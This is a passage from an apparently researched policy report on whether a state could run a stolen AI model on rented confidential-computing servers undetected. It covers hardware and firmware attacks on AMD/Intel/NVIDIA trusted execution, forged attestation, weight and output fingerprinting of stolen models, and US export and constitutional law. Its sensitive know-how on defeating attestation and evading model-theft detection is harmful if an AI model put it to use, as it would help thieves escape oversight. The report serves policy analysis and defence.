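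The manufacturers have mostly held to their exclusions. Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by advising customers to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected, which is awkward advice for customers who bought the technology to avoid trusting the platform's owner.

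### Attacks through software alone

Several attacks published in 2026 work against AMD's SEV-SNP without anyone opening the server. They start from software that a provider already controls.

| Attack | Made public | What the provider must control | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January 2026 | The host system | Its own code runs inside the virtual machine |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | The host system | Full access to memory, forged attestation |
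| Skyfall | November 2026 | The hypervisor | Reads memory |
| Mior | November 2026 | The hypervisor and BIOS | Reads and changes memory, forged attestation |

Fabricked worked every time the researchers tried it, according to Tom's Hardware. SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent such attacks, so AMD treats these flaws differently from physical attacks. AMD released microcode for StackWarp in July and October 2025, months before the flaw became public, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that AMD's first fixes for Mior and Skyfall date from August, but that server makers would get the full platform updates only in November and December. A provider with unpatched machines may therefore have been able to get at a renter's model for some months.

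A renter can normally refuse machines with outdated firmware, because attestation reports the firmware version. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that undermines this check on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Using only software, the researchers extracted the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys for each firmware version. A provider with that seed could presumably make an outdated machine report that it was up to date.

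Some cloud providers may be able to get at the model more easily, because they supply part of the software that starts the virtual machine. Sardar (2025), a researcher at TU Dresden, warned that closed-source firmware could contain a backdoor. He found that outsiders could inspect and rebuild this firmware at Amazon, but not at Microsoft or Google. A careful thief would avoid services with closed firmware or rent a whole physical server. On a physical server, the thief would also control the hypervisor that the attacks in the table rely on, so the provider would first have to break in, perhaps through the management controller.

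A provider might also learn secrets without reading any memory directly. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) examines which traces of a confidential virtual machine's activity remain visible to an Intel host, and reports that its tool can follow memory accesses in fine detail. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that recovered model weights by observing changes in encrypted memory. That method depends on activity in the processor's memory, so it would be much less useful against a model running on a GPU.

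### What the manufacturer could do

The renter's checks all end at a root certificate that belongs to Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. The Swiss government's cybersecurity centre (NCSC) says that, in practice, customers must trust the hardware supplier. According to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new key, could in principle produce a valid report of any measurements without having the chip.

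A manufacturer therefore has several powers over future sessions, but few over one that has already started.

| Action | Effect on a new session | Effect on a model already running |
|---|---|---|
| Sign altered firmware | The chip accepts it, and it could expose the weights | None on the GPU until a reset |
| Publish matching reference values | The altered firmware passes the renter's check | None |
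| Certify a false key | An unprotected machine passes as genuine | None until the next attestation |
| Withdraw a certificate | A renter that checks for revocation rejects the chip | None |

The manufacturer would normally need the provider's help to install altered firmware on the server. Together, the two could defeat the protection without any flaw in the hardware, and the renter would still see a valid signature and a matching measurement.

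A cautious renter could keep its own copy of older reference values and reject any firmware released later. That would protect it from new firmware written to catch it, but it would also miss fixes for security flaws found since. This would not help against a false key, because a forged report can contain the old measurements too. The renter could also insist on a chip whose certificate it had recorded earlier, but a new customer has no such record.

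In February 2025, Google found a weakness in how AMD processors check microcode signatures, which let researchers load malicious microcode on machines using SEV-SNP, according to the Unmitigated Risk timeline. A manufacturer that holds the signing key could sign malicious microcode itself, without needing such a flaw.

A session already running on the GPU is fairly safe from the manufacturer, because installing new firmware requires a reset, which wipes the weights. It is less certain that the session is safe on the CPU, because operating systems can load some microcode updates without restarting the machine.

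Revoking a certificate is also much weaker than a remote off switch. The chip keeps computing, and a thief who runs the verifier could ignore the revocation. That would be risky, because the manufacturer may have revoked the certificate after somebody extracted the key.

### Could a government compel it?

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, so an American court or agency would be the obvious source of such a demand. In the best-known precedent, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple in February 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone by writing software that would remove the phone's limits on guessing the passcode. The phone would run only software signed by Apple, so the FBI could not use its own. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case the following month after finding another way to unlock the phone. No higher court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

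The case shows that a government has asked a manufacturer to sign weakened software, but not that a chipmaker would have to obey such a request. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are not publicly known to have forged an attestation or signed altered firmware so that a government could read a confidential machine. A secret order might leave no public trace, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened.

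There is better evidence that governments gain physical access to equipment. In announcing Battering RAM, KU Leuven (2025) mentions the large-scale surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed as one way an attacker might reach a server's motherboard. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement or a government as one way to install their device. Both describe what an attacker could do, without reporting an actual case.

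A government investigating a theft would probably find it easier to go to the provider than to the chipmaker. The provider has the server, and its technicians can install an interposer without a signing key. A chipmaker that helped would risk the trust of all its customers for one investigation.

### The renter's own mistakes

Confidential computing does not stop software inside the virtual machine from sending secrets out. NVIDIA's threat model excludes vulnerable inference code, applications that log users' messages, and a compromised administrator of the key service. A crash report sent to the wrong place could contain a user's question or part of a key. An intruder who exploited a bug in the inference program could read whatever that program can, including the weights.

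Even a perfect attestation may not reveal that software is leaking data. Gloria Z describes an audit of WhatsApp's confidential AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which paid particular attention to settings that the launch measurement did not cover. If a setting outside the measurement can turn on logging, the software can leak data while every hash still matches.

The renter may also connect to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on a weakness that Sardar and his colleagues found in attested TLS, which combines an encrypted connection with proof of what is running at the other end. An attacker could make the client check a genuine server and then send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the proof to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected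 real products, including Meta's system for WhatsApp. If the renter is running a stolen model, the misdirected data could include the key to its weights.

A state's engineers would probably avoid the simplest errors by stripping down the software, blocking outgoing connections and turning off logs. They would still depend on a lot of code written by others, including NVIDIA's closed-source drivers. An investigator cannot count on finding a flaw in that code, but a renter who runs a service for a long time has many chances to make a mistake.

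### Relying on a rival's chips

A state that runs a stolen model on rented foreign GPUs would normally be trusting American chips. If the model was stolen from an American developer, the companies that hold the chips' signing keys are subject to the government most interested in catching the thief. Anyone who reads the virtual machine's memory could see the questions the state's analysts ask as well as the model, and those questions might identify the state even if it rented the GPUs through a front company.

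Chinese officials have publicly questioned whether NVIDIA's chips can be trusted. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips and said American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shut-down technology as mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor with the summons.

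NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors that let anyone access or control them remotely. The following month, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building in backdoors or kill switches would greatly help hackers.

NVIDIA's denial is plausible, since discovery of a hidden backdoor would badly damage its business. But the thief also has to worry about NVIDIA's power to sign firmware and certify keys, which is a documented part of the design. A chip sold without a backdoor could still accept altered firmware years later.

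Europeans raise similar concerns without alleging a secret feature. Sardar (2026) cites Europe's dependence on non-European chip manufacturers as an example of broken digital sovereignty.

This dependence might discourage a cautious state, but it is unlikely to rule out the plan. The manufacturer would first have to learn which of its many chips was running the model. Requests to NVIDIA's online attestation services might reveal which one, but the renter can avoid some of these requests by running the verifier itself. The state might also decide that a small risk of exposure is acceptable for a short project.

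### Could oversight depend on these weaknesses?

These weaknesses might help investigators. If a provider can break a confidential machine's protections for less than $200, perhaps a court could order it to do so when there is good reason to suspect a renter. The argument is strongest for the physical attacks, because no simple software patch can repair the missing safeguards and the same servers will probably stay in use for years.

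These attacks could work for a single investigation, but the authorities would need a specific suspect, a cooperative provider and a server prepared in advance. They would also need skilled people, and the published prices cover only parts, not research and labour. The attacks depend on the provider's control of the host software too, which it would lose if the suspect rented a whole physical server.

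Exploiting security flaws would be a poor basis for routine oversight. AMD fixes the software flaws it learns about, sometimes before they become public, and a renter can demand the latest firmware. Manufacturers may also fix flaws they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that requires physical access to exploit and falls outside the company's guarantees, but AMD still released fixes for it in December 2025. Future processors could also restore the missing memory safeguards.

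Renters can adapt too. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to check where a processor is, or to accept only named processors in secure buildings. These checks protect customers against an unknown operator with an interposer, but less so against an established cloud company acting under a court order, because its data centre is the kind of site that passes them.

The greatest difficulty is that honest customers use the same processors. An extracted Intel attestation key can sign a false report for any workload, so whoever holds it could deceive a hospital as easily as they could deceive a thief. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that a valid signature does not show whether the key was authorised or extracted by an attacker. Providers and police would have to guard such keys as carefully as the manufacturers guard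 their own.

A government that relied on these weaknesses would also have a reason to leave them unfixed. That would harm AI developers too, because confidential computing also protects their model weights.

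## Could a stolen model be recognised if someone looked?

If an inspector gets past the protection, or the renter lets one in, the inspector will find a file of about a trillion numbers that doesn't contain the owner's name. To recognise a stolen model, the inspector needs something from the developer to compare the numbers with.

### An exact hash

The simplest thing to compare is a hash of the weight file. A toy hash shows how this works. Take a model with four weights and write them in hundredths, so that 0.52 becomes 52. Start with *h* = 0 and go through the weights in order, each time replacing *h* with

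*(31 × h + w) mod 997*

where *w* is the weight and "mod" again means the remainder. The last value of *h* is the hash.

| Weights | Change | Toy hash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52, −1.31, 0.08, 2.47 | None | 20 |
| 0.53, −1.31, 0.08, 2.47 | One weight raised by 0.01 | 898 |
| 0.50, −1.30, 0.10, 2.50 | All weights rounded to one decimal place | 287 |

The three models would behave almost identically, but their hashes are unrelated. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has the same property and produces a 256-bit result, so two different files will practically never share one. If two hashes match, the files are therefore virtually certain to be identical, but hashes can't be used to measure how similar two different files are.

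A thief could change the hash without meaning to hide anything. Mistral Large 4, the trillion-parameter model used earlier as a stand-in, fits on eight H100s only at 4 bits per weight, so a renter with that server would have to convert the file, which changes the hash. Further training or saving the weights in another file format also changes it. But if the thief trains a small set of additional weights and keeps them in a separate file, the original file still matches.

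Exact hashes may be more useful for clearing honest customers. A company running an unmodified public model could show that its file's hash matches the public model's, but the inspector would also need to know that the server is running that file.

### Comparing the weights

A weight fingerprint is a feature of the weights that stays much the same when somebody modifies the model. Such features exist because training starts from random numbers. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with unrelated weights, even if they learn from the same data. Further training usually changes the weights only slightly, so a modified copy still resembles the original.

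One of the simplest fingerprints records how widely the weights are spread in each layer. *modelDNA* (2026) uses the standard deviations of the attention matrices, the parts of a model that relate each word to the others. It then calculates the correlation between two models' fingerprints, with 1 being a perfect match. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7, and models derived from one another score above 0.9.

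A more exact test comes from Stanford, where Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared individual rows of weights. Most language models consist of a stack of blocks, and each block contains thousands of small computing units. Each unit has its own row of weights. For one block, the test works like this:

1. Compare every row in the first model with every row in the second by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two rows point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
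2. Pair off the rows so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the pairs follow the original order, with row 1 matched to row 1, row 2 to row 2, and so on.

The third step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If a block has *h* rows and row *i* of the first model pairs with row *π(i)* of the second, the correlation is

*r = 1 − 6 × Σ(π(i) − i)² ÷ (h × (h² − 1))*

In a copy, every row pairs with its own counterpart, so the sum of the squared differences is zero and *r* = 1. In an unrelated model, the pairs are in random order. With five rows, for example, the order 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 gives squared differences of 9, 1, 4, 4 and 4, which add up to 22. This makes *r* = 1 − 132 ÷ 120 = −0.1, which is close to no correlation.

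The next step turns *r* into a p-value, the probability that two independent models would line up at least this well by chance. The test computes

*t = r × √((h − 2) ÷ (1 − r²))*

and looks up the result in a standard distribution. It then combines the p-values from all the blocks by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. Many blocks that each point weakly the same way can together give strong evidence.

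The researchers tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent (below 10⁻³⁰⁷). One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the original. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

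To check for false matches, researchers trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting numbers and the order of the data. The test's p-values at four stages of training were between 0.64 and 0.82, so it gave no sign of a link. A second test, for models with different designs, gave a p-value of 0.027 at one stage. An inspector using the common 5% threshold would have called that a match. But the same test gives p-values hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller for related models, so a far stricter threshold would miss few of them.

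The best published results on heavily modified models come from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*. Their method first uses the two models' word tables to line up their internal dimensions, and then compares the attention matrices layer by layer. They tested 60 pairs of related models, ten for each of six kinds of modification:

- fine-tuning on examples of good answers
- long further training, in one case on 5.5 trillion tokens
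- reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers
- adding images, video or sound
- pruning, which removes part of the model
- upcycling, which turns one network into several cooperating ones

The method identified all 60 related pairs of models and matched none of the 90 unrelated pairs. Ordinary fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored between 96% and 99.99% similarity to the original, while no unrelated pair scored above 1.5%. The hardest case was a Llama 3 model pruned from 8 billion parameters to about 1 billion, but its similarity score was still 12 standard deviations from the average for unrelated pairs. Each comparison took less than 30 seconds on a single older gaming GPU.

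Ninety pairs are too few to establish a very low error rate. A method that wrongly matched 3% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one-in-fifteen chance of making no mistakes on 90 independent pairs. The wide gap between the scores suggests the true rate is much lower, though.

Most of the models in these studies have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest have about 70 billion. Nobody has published such a test on the weights of a closed frontier model. The tests should be stronger on larger models, which have more rows to compare. Developers of closed frontier models could check this on their own models.

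### Comparing the answers

Checking an output fingerprint requires access only to the running model, not to its weights. The checker sends the model chosen questions and compares its answers with those of the developer's model.

Some methods use ordinary questions and compare style or content. Others search for unusual questions to which only the developer's model and its descendants give a particular answer. With *n* such questions, the score is

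*matching answers ÷ n*

and the tester declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold set in advance.

A developer can also train a secret response pattern into its model, but this works only if the pattern was in the weights before the thief copied them. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes a pattern that survived every kind of fine-tuning tried and the removal of up to half the weights, whereas the earlier planted fingerprints it tested did not survive the fine-tuning. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads an owner's code over many answers and adds error correction, so the code can still be recovered if a few answers change. In tests on three model families, the code remained almost intact after fine-tuning on three data sets, and between 97% and 100% of its bits were still correct when the weights were stored at 4 bits.

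Without a planted pattern, output fingerprints are much less reliable. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes this to answers being more random and less stable than weights. The same model can answer differently each time, and its operator can completely change its style by adding hidden instructions. *AdaptPrint* (2026) tries to address this by choosing each question based on the model's previous answers, and reports better results than earlier methods across a range of instructions and settings.

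### How often are they wrong?

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods of recognising derived models on the same 149 models, all derived from seven public ones. It set each method to allow false matches on 1% of unrelated models and measured the share of derived models the method found.

| Method | What it compares | Derived models found |
|---|---|---|
| PDF | Spread of the weights in each layer | 99.2% |
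| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 94.3% |
| REEF | The model's internal activity | 63.4% |
| Gradient | How the weights would respond to training | 37.4% |
| MET | The statistical distribution of answers | 35.6% |
| SEF | The average meaning of answers | 28.2% |
| LLMmap | Answers, as encoded by a neural network | 25.3% |
| TRAP | Replies to specially constructed questions | 22.7% |

The last four methods use only the model's answers, and even the best of them missed almost two-thirds of the derived models. Storing the weights at lower precision defeats an exact hash, but PDF and HuRef still separated derived models from unrelated ones perfectly.

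Results also depend heavily on which models researchers test. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, the method that Shao and colleagues call PDF found only 75% of derived models at the same error rate. Those tests included more models that had been pruned or retrained for a long time, which are harder to recognise. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) likewise found that two older weight-based measures scored clearly lower on some fine-tuned models, while its own method, which follows how a model's computation develops, stayed close to a perfect score.

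A 1% error rate is too high for searching through many customers. In the earlier example of one thief among 1,000 renters, it would wrongly flag about ten honest ones. Even with PDF's 99.2% detection rate, a flagged renter would be the thief only about 9% of the time. The Stanford test allows a much stricter threshold. If the inspector accepts only p-values below one in a million, the expected number of false matches among 1,000 renters is 0.001, so a match almost certainly means that the weights are related. This guarantee holds whatever the renter did, as long as the developer trained its own model in the usual way.

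Output methods can give false positives when two models have similar training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives the example of two versions of Pythia, a public research model, which its developers trained separately, one on the full data set and one on the same data with duplicates removed. An earlier output test of whether the two were independent gave a p-value of about one in 100,000, which would normally count as strong evidence that one was a copy of the other.

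These figures mostly describe ordinary modifications, and they could be worse against a thief who tries to remove the fingerprint. Researchers have only begun to study such attempts.

### Who can ask the questions?

If the front company offers the stolen model to the public as a chatbot, the developer can open an account and question it like anyone else, without the cloud provider's help or permission. Confidential computing does not prevent this, because it protects the model inside the server, not the answers sent to users. A match with the developer's own model would point to the company behind the chatbot, though not necessarily to the cloud that hosts it.

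A state that uses the model for its own analysts has no reason to offer public access. Only its staff can send questions, and the provider sees only encrypted traffic, so nobody outside could use an output fingerprint, planted or not, unless a member of staff cooperated. Checking a weight fingerprint would require access to the protected machine, or a program that runs the check inside it.

The thief therefore chooses how exposed the model is. Selling access to it brings in money but lets outsiders test it. Outsiders cannot test a model that is used only in private, which is the use a state would most want to hide.

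### What would the developer have to hand over?

Every method needs reference material from the developer. The most thorough option is a complete copy of the weights, which would let an inspector run any comparison, including ones invented later. It would also give spies another place to steal the model from. If inspectors worked at several cloud companies in several countries, each would hold a working copy, and the model's security would depend on the least secure of them.

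Some tests need only part of the weights. In Llama 2 7B, the rows used by the Stanford test make up about a fifth of the weights, and the matrices used by AWM about 18%. Nobody could run a model from such a fraction, but a company that keeps its weights secret would be reluctant to give away that much. The Stanford test can also work from a single block, which would be less than 1% of the weights, but the evidence is weaker.

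| Check | What the developer supplies | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | 32 bytes for each version of the file | Practically none |
| Spread of the weights | A few hundred numbers | Reveals the number of layers |
| Row matching or AWM | Up to about a fifth of the weights | Exposes part of the model |
| Any weight comparison | All the weights | A thief could run the model |
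| Output fingerprint | Questions and expected answers | The questions become known |

A compact fingerprint largely avoids the theft risk, because the developer computes it on its own machines and hands over only the result. For a model with 60 layers and four attention matrices in each, the list of standard deviations would contain 240 numbers, far too few to rebuild a trillion weights. The inspector runs the same calculation on the suspect model and compares the two lists. This also needs little computing power, as *modelDNA* describes scans that take two minutes on a laptop. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues build a different compact fingerprint from singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches data in its main directions.

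The compact fingerprint is less accurate. Two unrelated models can reach a correlation of 0.7 on the standard-deviation profile, compared with a similarity of at most 1.5% in AWM, so the profile separates related models from unrelated ones less clearly. An inspector could use the compact fingerprint as a first filter and ask the developer to take part in a fuller comparison only after a match.

The inspector would also have to trust that the fingerprint comes from the developer's model. A company could submit the fingerprint of a widely used public model, by mistake or to harm its competitors, and the inspector would then flag many honest customers. Comparing each submission with well-known public models first would catch this. A developer would have to submit a new hash for every update, but not a new fingerprint, because later versions of a model normally match the one they came from.

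Output fingerprints carry less risk of theft, but a set of secret questions loses value once a developer has used it to prove its case, because the other side then knows the questions. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that a developer needs to plant many fingerprints in each model.

### Copied or imitated?

A model can resemble another without containing any of its weights. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, may pass on the stronger model's phrasing, habits and mistakes, so the two could have matching output fingerprints.

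A weight fingerprint does not detect this kind of imitation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if its training started from its own random weights, and *modelDNA* calls distillation "invisible to weight forensics by construction". The tests in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reward a method for matching models that inherited weights and penalise it for matching distilled ones.

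One company may also do both, starting from a public model's weights and training them further on a closed model's answers. Shao and colleagues count a model as derived only if it inherited weights. Their derived models include some labelled as distilled, and the two best weight methods separated these perfectly from unrelated models. The match identifies the model that supplied the weights, which may not be the one that supplied the answers.

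Detecting distillation itself takes other methods, and they are less mature:

- *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found it very hard to name the teacher from the finished student alone. It became feasible with an earlier version of the student, because the researchers could see whose answers the student had moved towards.
- *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) covers models that send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Students tend to inherit the teacher's pattern of choices, and the method recognised distillation with up to 94% accuracy.
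- *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs the student's weights but not the teacher's, which would spare a closed developer from handing over its own.

If a Chinese chatbot answers like Claude, its operator can say it trained the chatbot on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. Distillation may break Anthropic's terms of service, but it doesn't require breaking into Anthropic's systems. Matching outputs alone are therefore poor evidence of stolen weights, and they become weaker evidence as distillation becomes more common.

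A strong match between two models' weights is much harder to explain away, but it can still have an innocent explanation. The renter may have a licence, or both models may descend from the same public one, which comparing them with that model would reveal. If the developer trained its model from scratch, never released the weights and never licensed them to the renter, theft is almost the only remaining explanation for a match, although the match does not show who carried it out.

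## What may a government require a provider to do?

A weight fingerprint identifies a stolen model only if somebody can compare it with the running copy. A government that suspects a renter could demand that the provider hand over the renter's identity, a report of measurable use such as GPU-hours and power, and the contents of the machine. If the renter uses confidential computing, the provider can supply the identity and the usage report but not the machine's contents.

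| Demand | US law in December 2026 | Does it cover running an existing model? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | No general duty, but an export rule requires ownership checks at foreign data centres that use advanced American chips | Yes |
| Report measurable use | No general duty, as a 2024 proposal has not become law | No, the proposal covered only training |
| Hand over content | A warrant can require it for a particular account | Yes |
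| Build a way to decrypt content | No general duty | No duty exists for either |

### The 2024 proposal

In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed rules for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. According to a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control agency, these companies and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programmes, much as banks do.

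The companies would also have to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Fist writes in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* that each report would be due within 15 days and would cover the amount of computation, the expected dates and the security of the weights. Commerce could also order providers to cut off a foreign customer with a pattern of malicious activity, but the providers would have 180 days to comply.

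The identification duty would apply to foreign customers whatever they ran, while the reporting duty covered only training. A front company running a stolen, already trained model would have to identify itself, but the provider would have no training run to report.

Neither duty appears to be in force. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty but left in place the 2021 order, from his first term, behind the identification duty. The AGORA database of AI laws lists the proposal as not enacted, but its entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, relies on a copy from March 2025. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) still called the proposal a draft that autumn, and there is no sign that Commerce has finalized it since.

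### Renting chips from abroad

Until November 2026, BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export, because the provider sends the customer no chip, software or technology. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from Macau or any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

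The rule also applies to foreign providers that already have the chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that later starts serving such companies above the limit needs its own authorisation. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including their indirect ownership. If the data centre will not supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

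BIS says it wants to stop these companies from training advanced models, but the licence requirement depends on who gets the computing power and how much they get, so it also covers running a model. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that this exemption does not cover systems with generative models.

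The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

*trillions of operations per second × bits per number*

An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. An eight-GPU server, enough for a government department, uses about 1% of the limit. The service in the earlier example, with 10,000 people waiting for answers, needed 640 GPUs. At about 36,000 TPP each, 640 B200s would total 23 million TPP, nearly twice the limit.

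A small rental could still matter at a data centre with many customers from the listed countries, because one more server could push their total over the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the limit as an aggregate for companies from those countries, counted across linked data centres. To count a rental towards it, the data centre would have to know whom the renter worked for.

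The rule covers access through an intermediary, so it formally applies to a Singaporean front for a Chinese parent. But the licence requirement depends on the provider's "knowledge", which in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a good front company keeps the provider from having that awareness. Fist raised the same problem with the 2024 proposal, since a customer who can afford a frontier training run can also afford shell companies and false papers. The rule does not cover a thief from a country that is not on the list.

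The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed Congress for new powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed them. The Remote Access Security Act would provide those powers by letting BIS require licences for remote access itself and punish violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

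The House bill applies where use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). That wording is broad enough to cover running a model as well as training one. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* finds the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too limited, so that version may be narrower. In mid-November, WilmerHale still described the act as proposed. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

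*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that a second bill, the Cloud Security Act introduced in June, would let providers tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries. At present, the Stored Communications Act generally stops a cloud company from volunteering a customer's records to the government, with exceptions such as emergencies.

### Is there an export control on weights?

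No US export control now specifically covers model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created one, 4E091, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November rule removed the control, along with the provision extending it to some weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Removing the licence requirement makes little difference to theft, because a thief is unlikely to apply for a licence. Stealing the weights is still a crime. The Economic Espionage Act covers anyone who steals trade secrets for a foreign government or knowingly receives them for that purpose. It applies to conduct abroad if an act that furthered the crime took place in the United States. Copying the weights from a developer's American servers would normally qualify, which gives prosecutors a basis for seeking a warrant.

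### The constitutional limits

Congress could require more of providers, within constitutional limits. Lu, a Stanford law student at the time of writing, argues that the government can probably require reports of objective measurements but may not be able to force access to protected content.

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, but it generally does not protect information that people voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied this principle to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Lu places usage logs and the amount of computing power a customer buys in the same category, because providers already keep these records for ordinary business reasons.

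Lu thinks encrypted content is different. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to treat months of phone-location records as voluntarily shared, because people can hardly avoid carrying a phone. Confidential computing strengthens the customer's case, since the customer has deliberately hidden the data, like someone who locks a briefcase. Courts have not settled whether the briefcase comparison applies to the cloud. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption does not create a right to privacy, because deciphering a text is like translating it. Other scholars reply that decryption differs from translation because police can learn a language but cannot guess a key.

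Whether the law requires a scan also matters, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government and not private companies acting for themselves. Google compares customers' files with hashes of known child-abuse images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government, since no law required the scans. If Congress ordered every provider to scan large rentals for a stolen model's fingerprint, the argument that providers were acting privately would be much weaker, and the scans might need warrants.

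Lu's other argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts are lenient when a business has to disclose plain facts, so they would probably uphold a duty to report names and GPU-hours. They might strike down a duty to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously, because the provider would be giving an opinion.

The hardest question is whether a government may order a provider to write decryption software. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and Lu argues that a backdoor would force a provider to contradict its privacy promises, so the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. A backdoor into every customer's data would be far too broad, especially since determined users could add their own encryption.

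The argument about measurements is the safest of these. The one about compelled code is less certain, because some scholars think purely functional code is not speech, and the dispute over Apple's iPhone ended before any higher court ruled. Lu's objections also apply mainly to general surveillance. A judge can authorise a search of one account when investigators show probable cause, and an order about a single server would be much narrower than a universal backdoor. Fitting an interposer to that server's memory might not require the provider to write any code, in which case the speech argument would hardly apply.

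### When the customer is a foreign government

The leading cases suggest that a foreign government renting servers outside the United States would have little constitutional protection. Lu does not discuss such renters.

In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents, working with Mexican police, searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant. The Court reasoned that he was a foreigner with no significant voluntary connection to the United States and that the property was abroad. A state that rents a Malaysian server through a Malaysian front is in a similar position. It could argue that a contract with an American cloud company is a sufficient connection, but that argument would be weak.

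Moving the server to the United States might not change the result. In *United States v. Mohamud* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the government did not need a warrant to collect the emails of a foreigner who was abroad, even though it collected them in the United States.

First Amendment protection has a similar limit. In 2013, the Supreme Court held that the government could not make American aid organisations adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of funding. In 2020, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, it held that their legally separate foreign affiliates did not have this protection. By the same reasoning, an American cloud company could object on First Amendment grounds to writing a backdoor, but its subsidiary in Malaysia probably could not.

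| Who objects | Fourth Amendment claim over the contents | First Amendment claim against writing a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign state using a foreign front company | Probably none | None |
| Front company incorporated in the United States | Probably yes | Only if the order were addressed to it |
| American provider | Generally cannot assert its customer's rights | Yes, though untested |
| The provider's foreign subsidiary | Probably none | Probably none |

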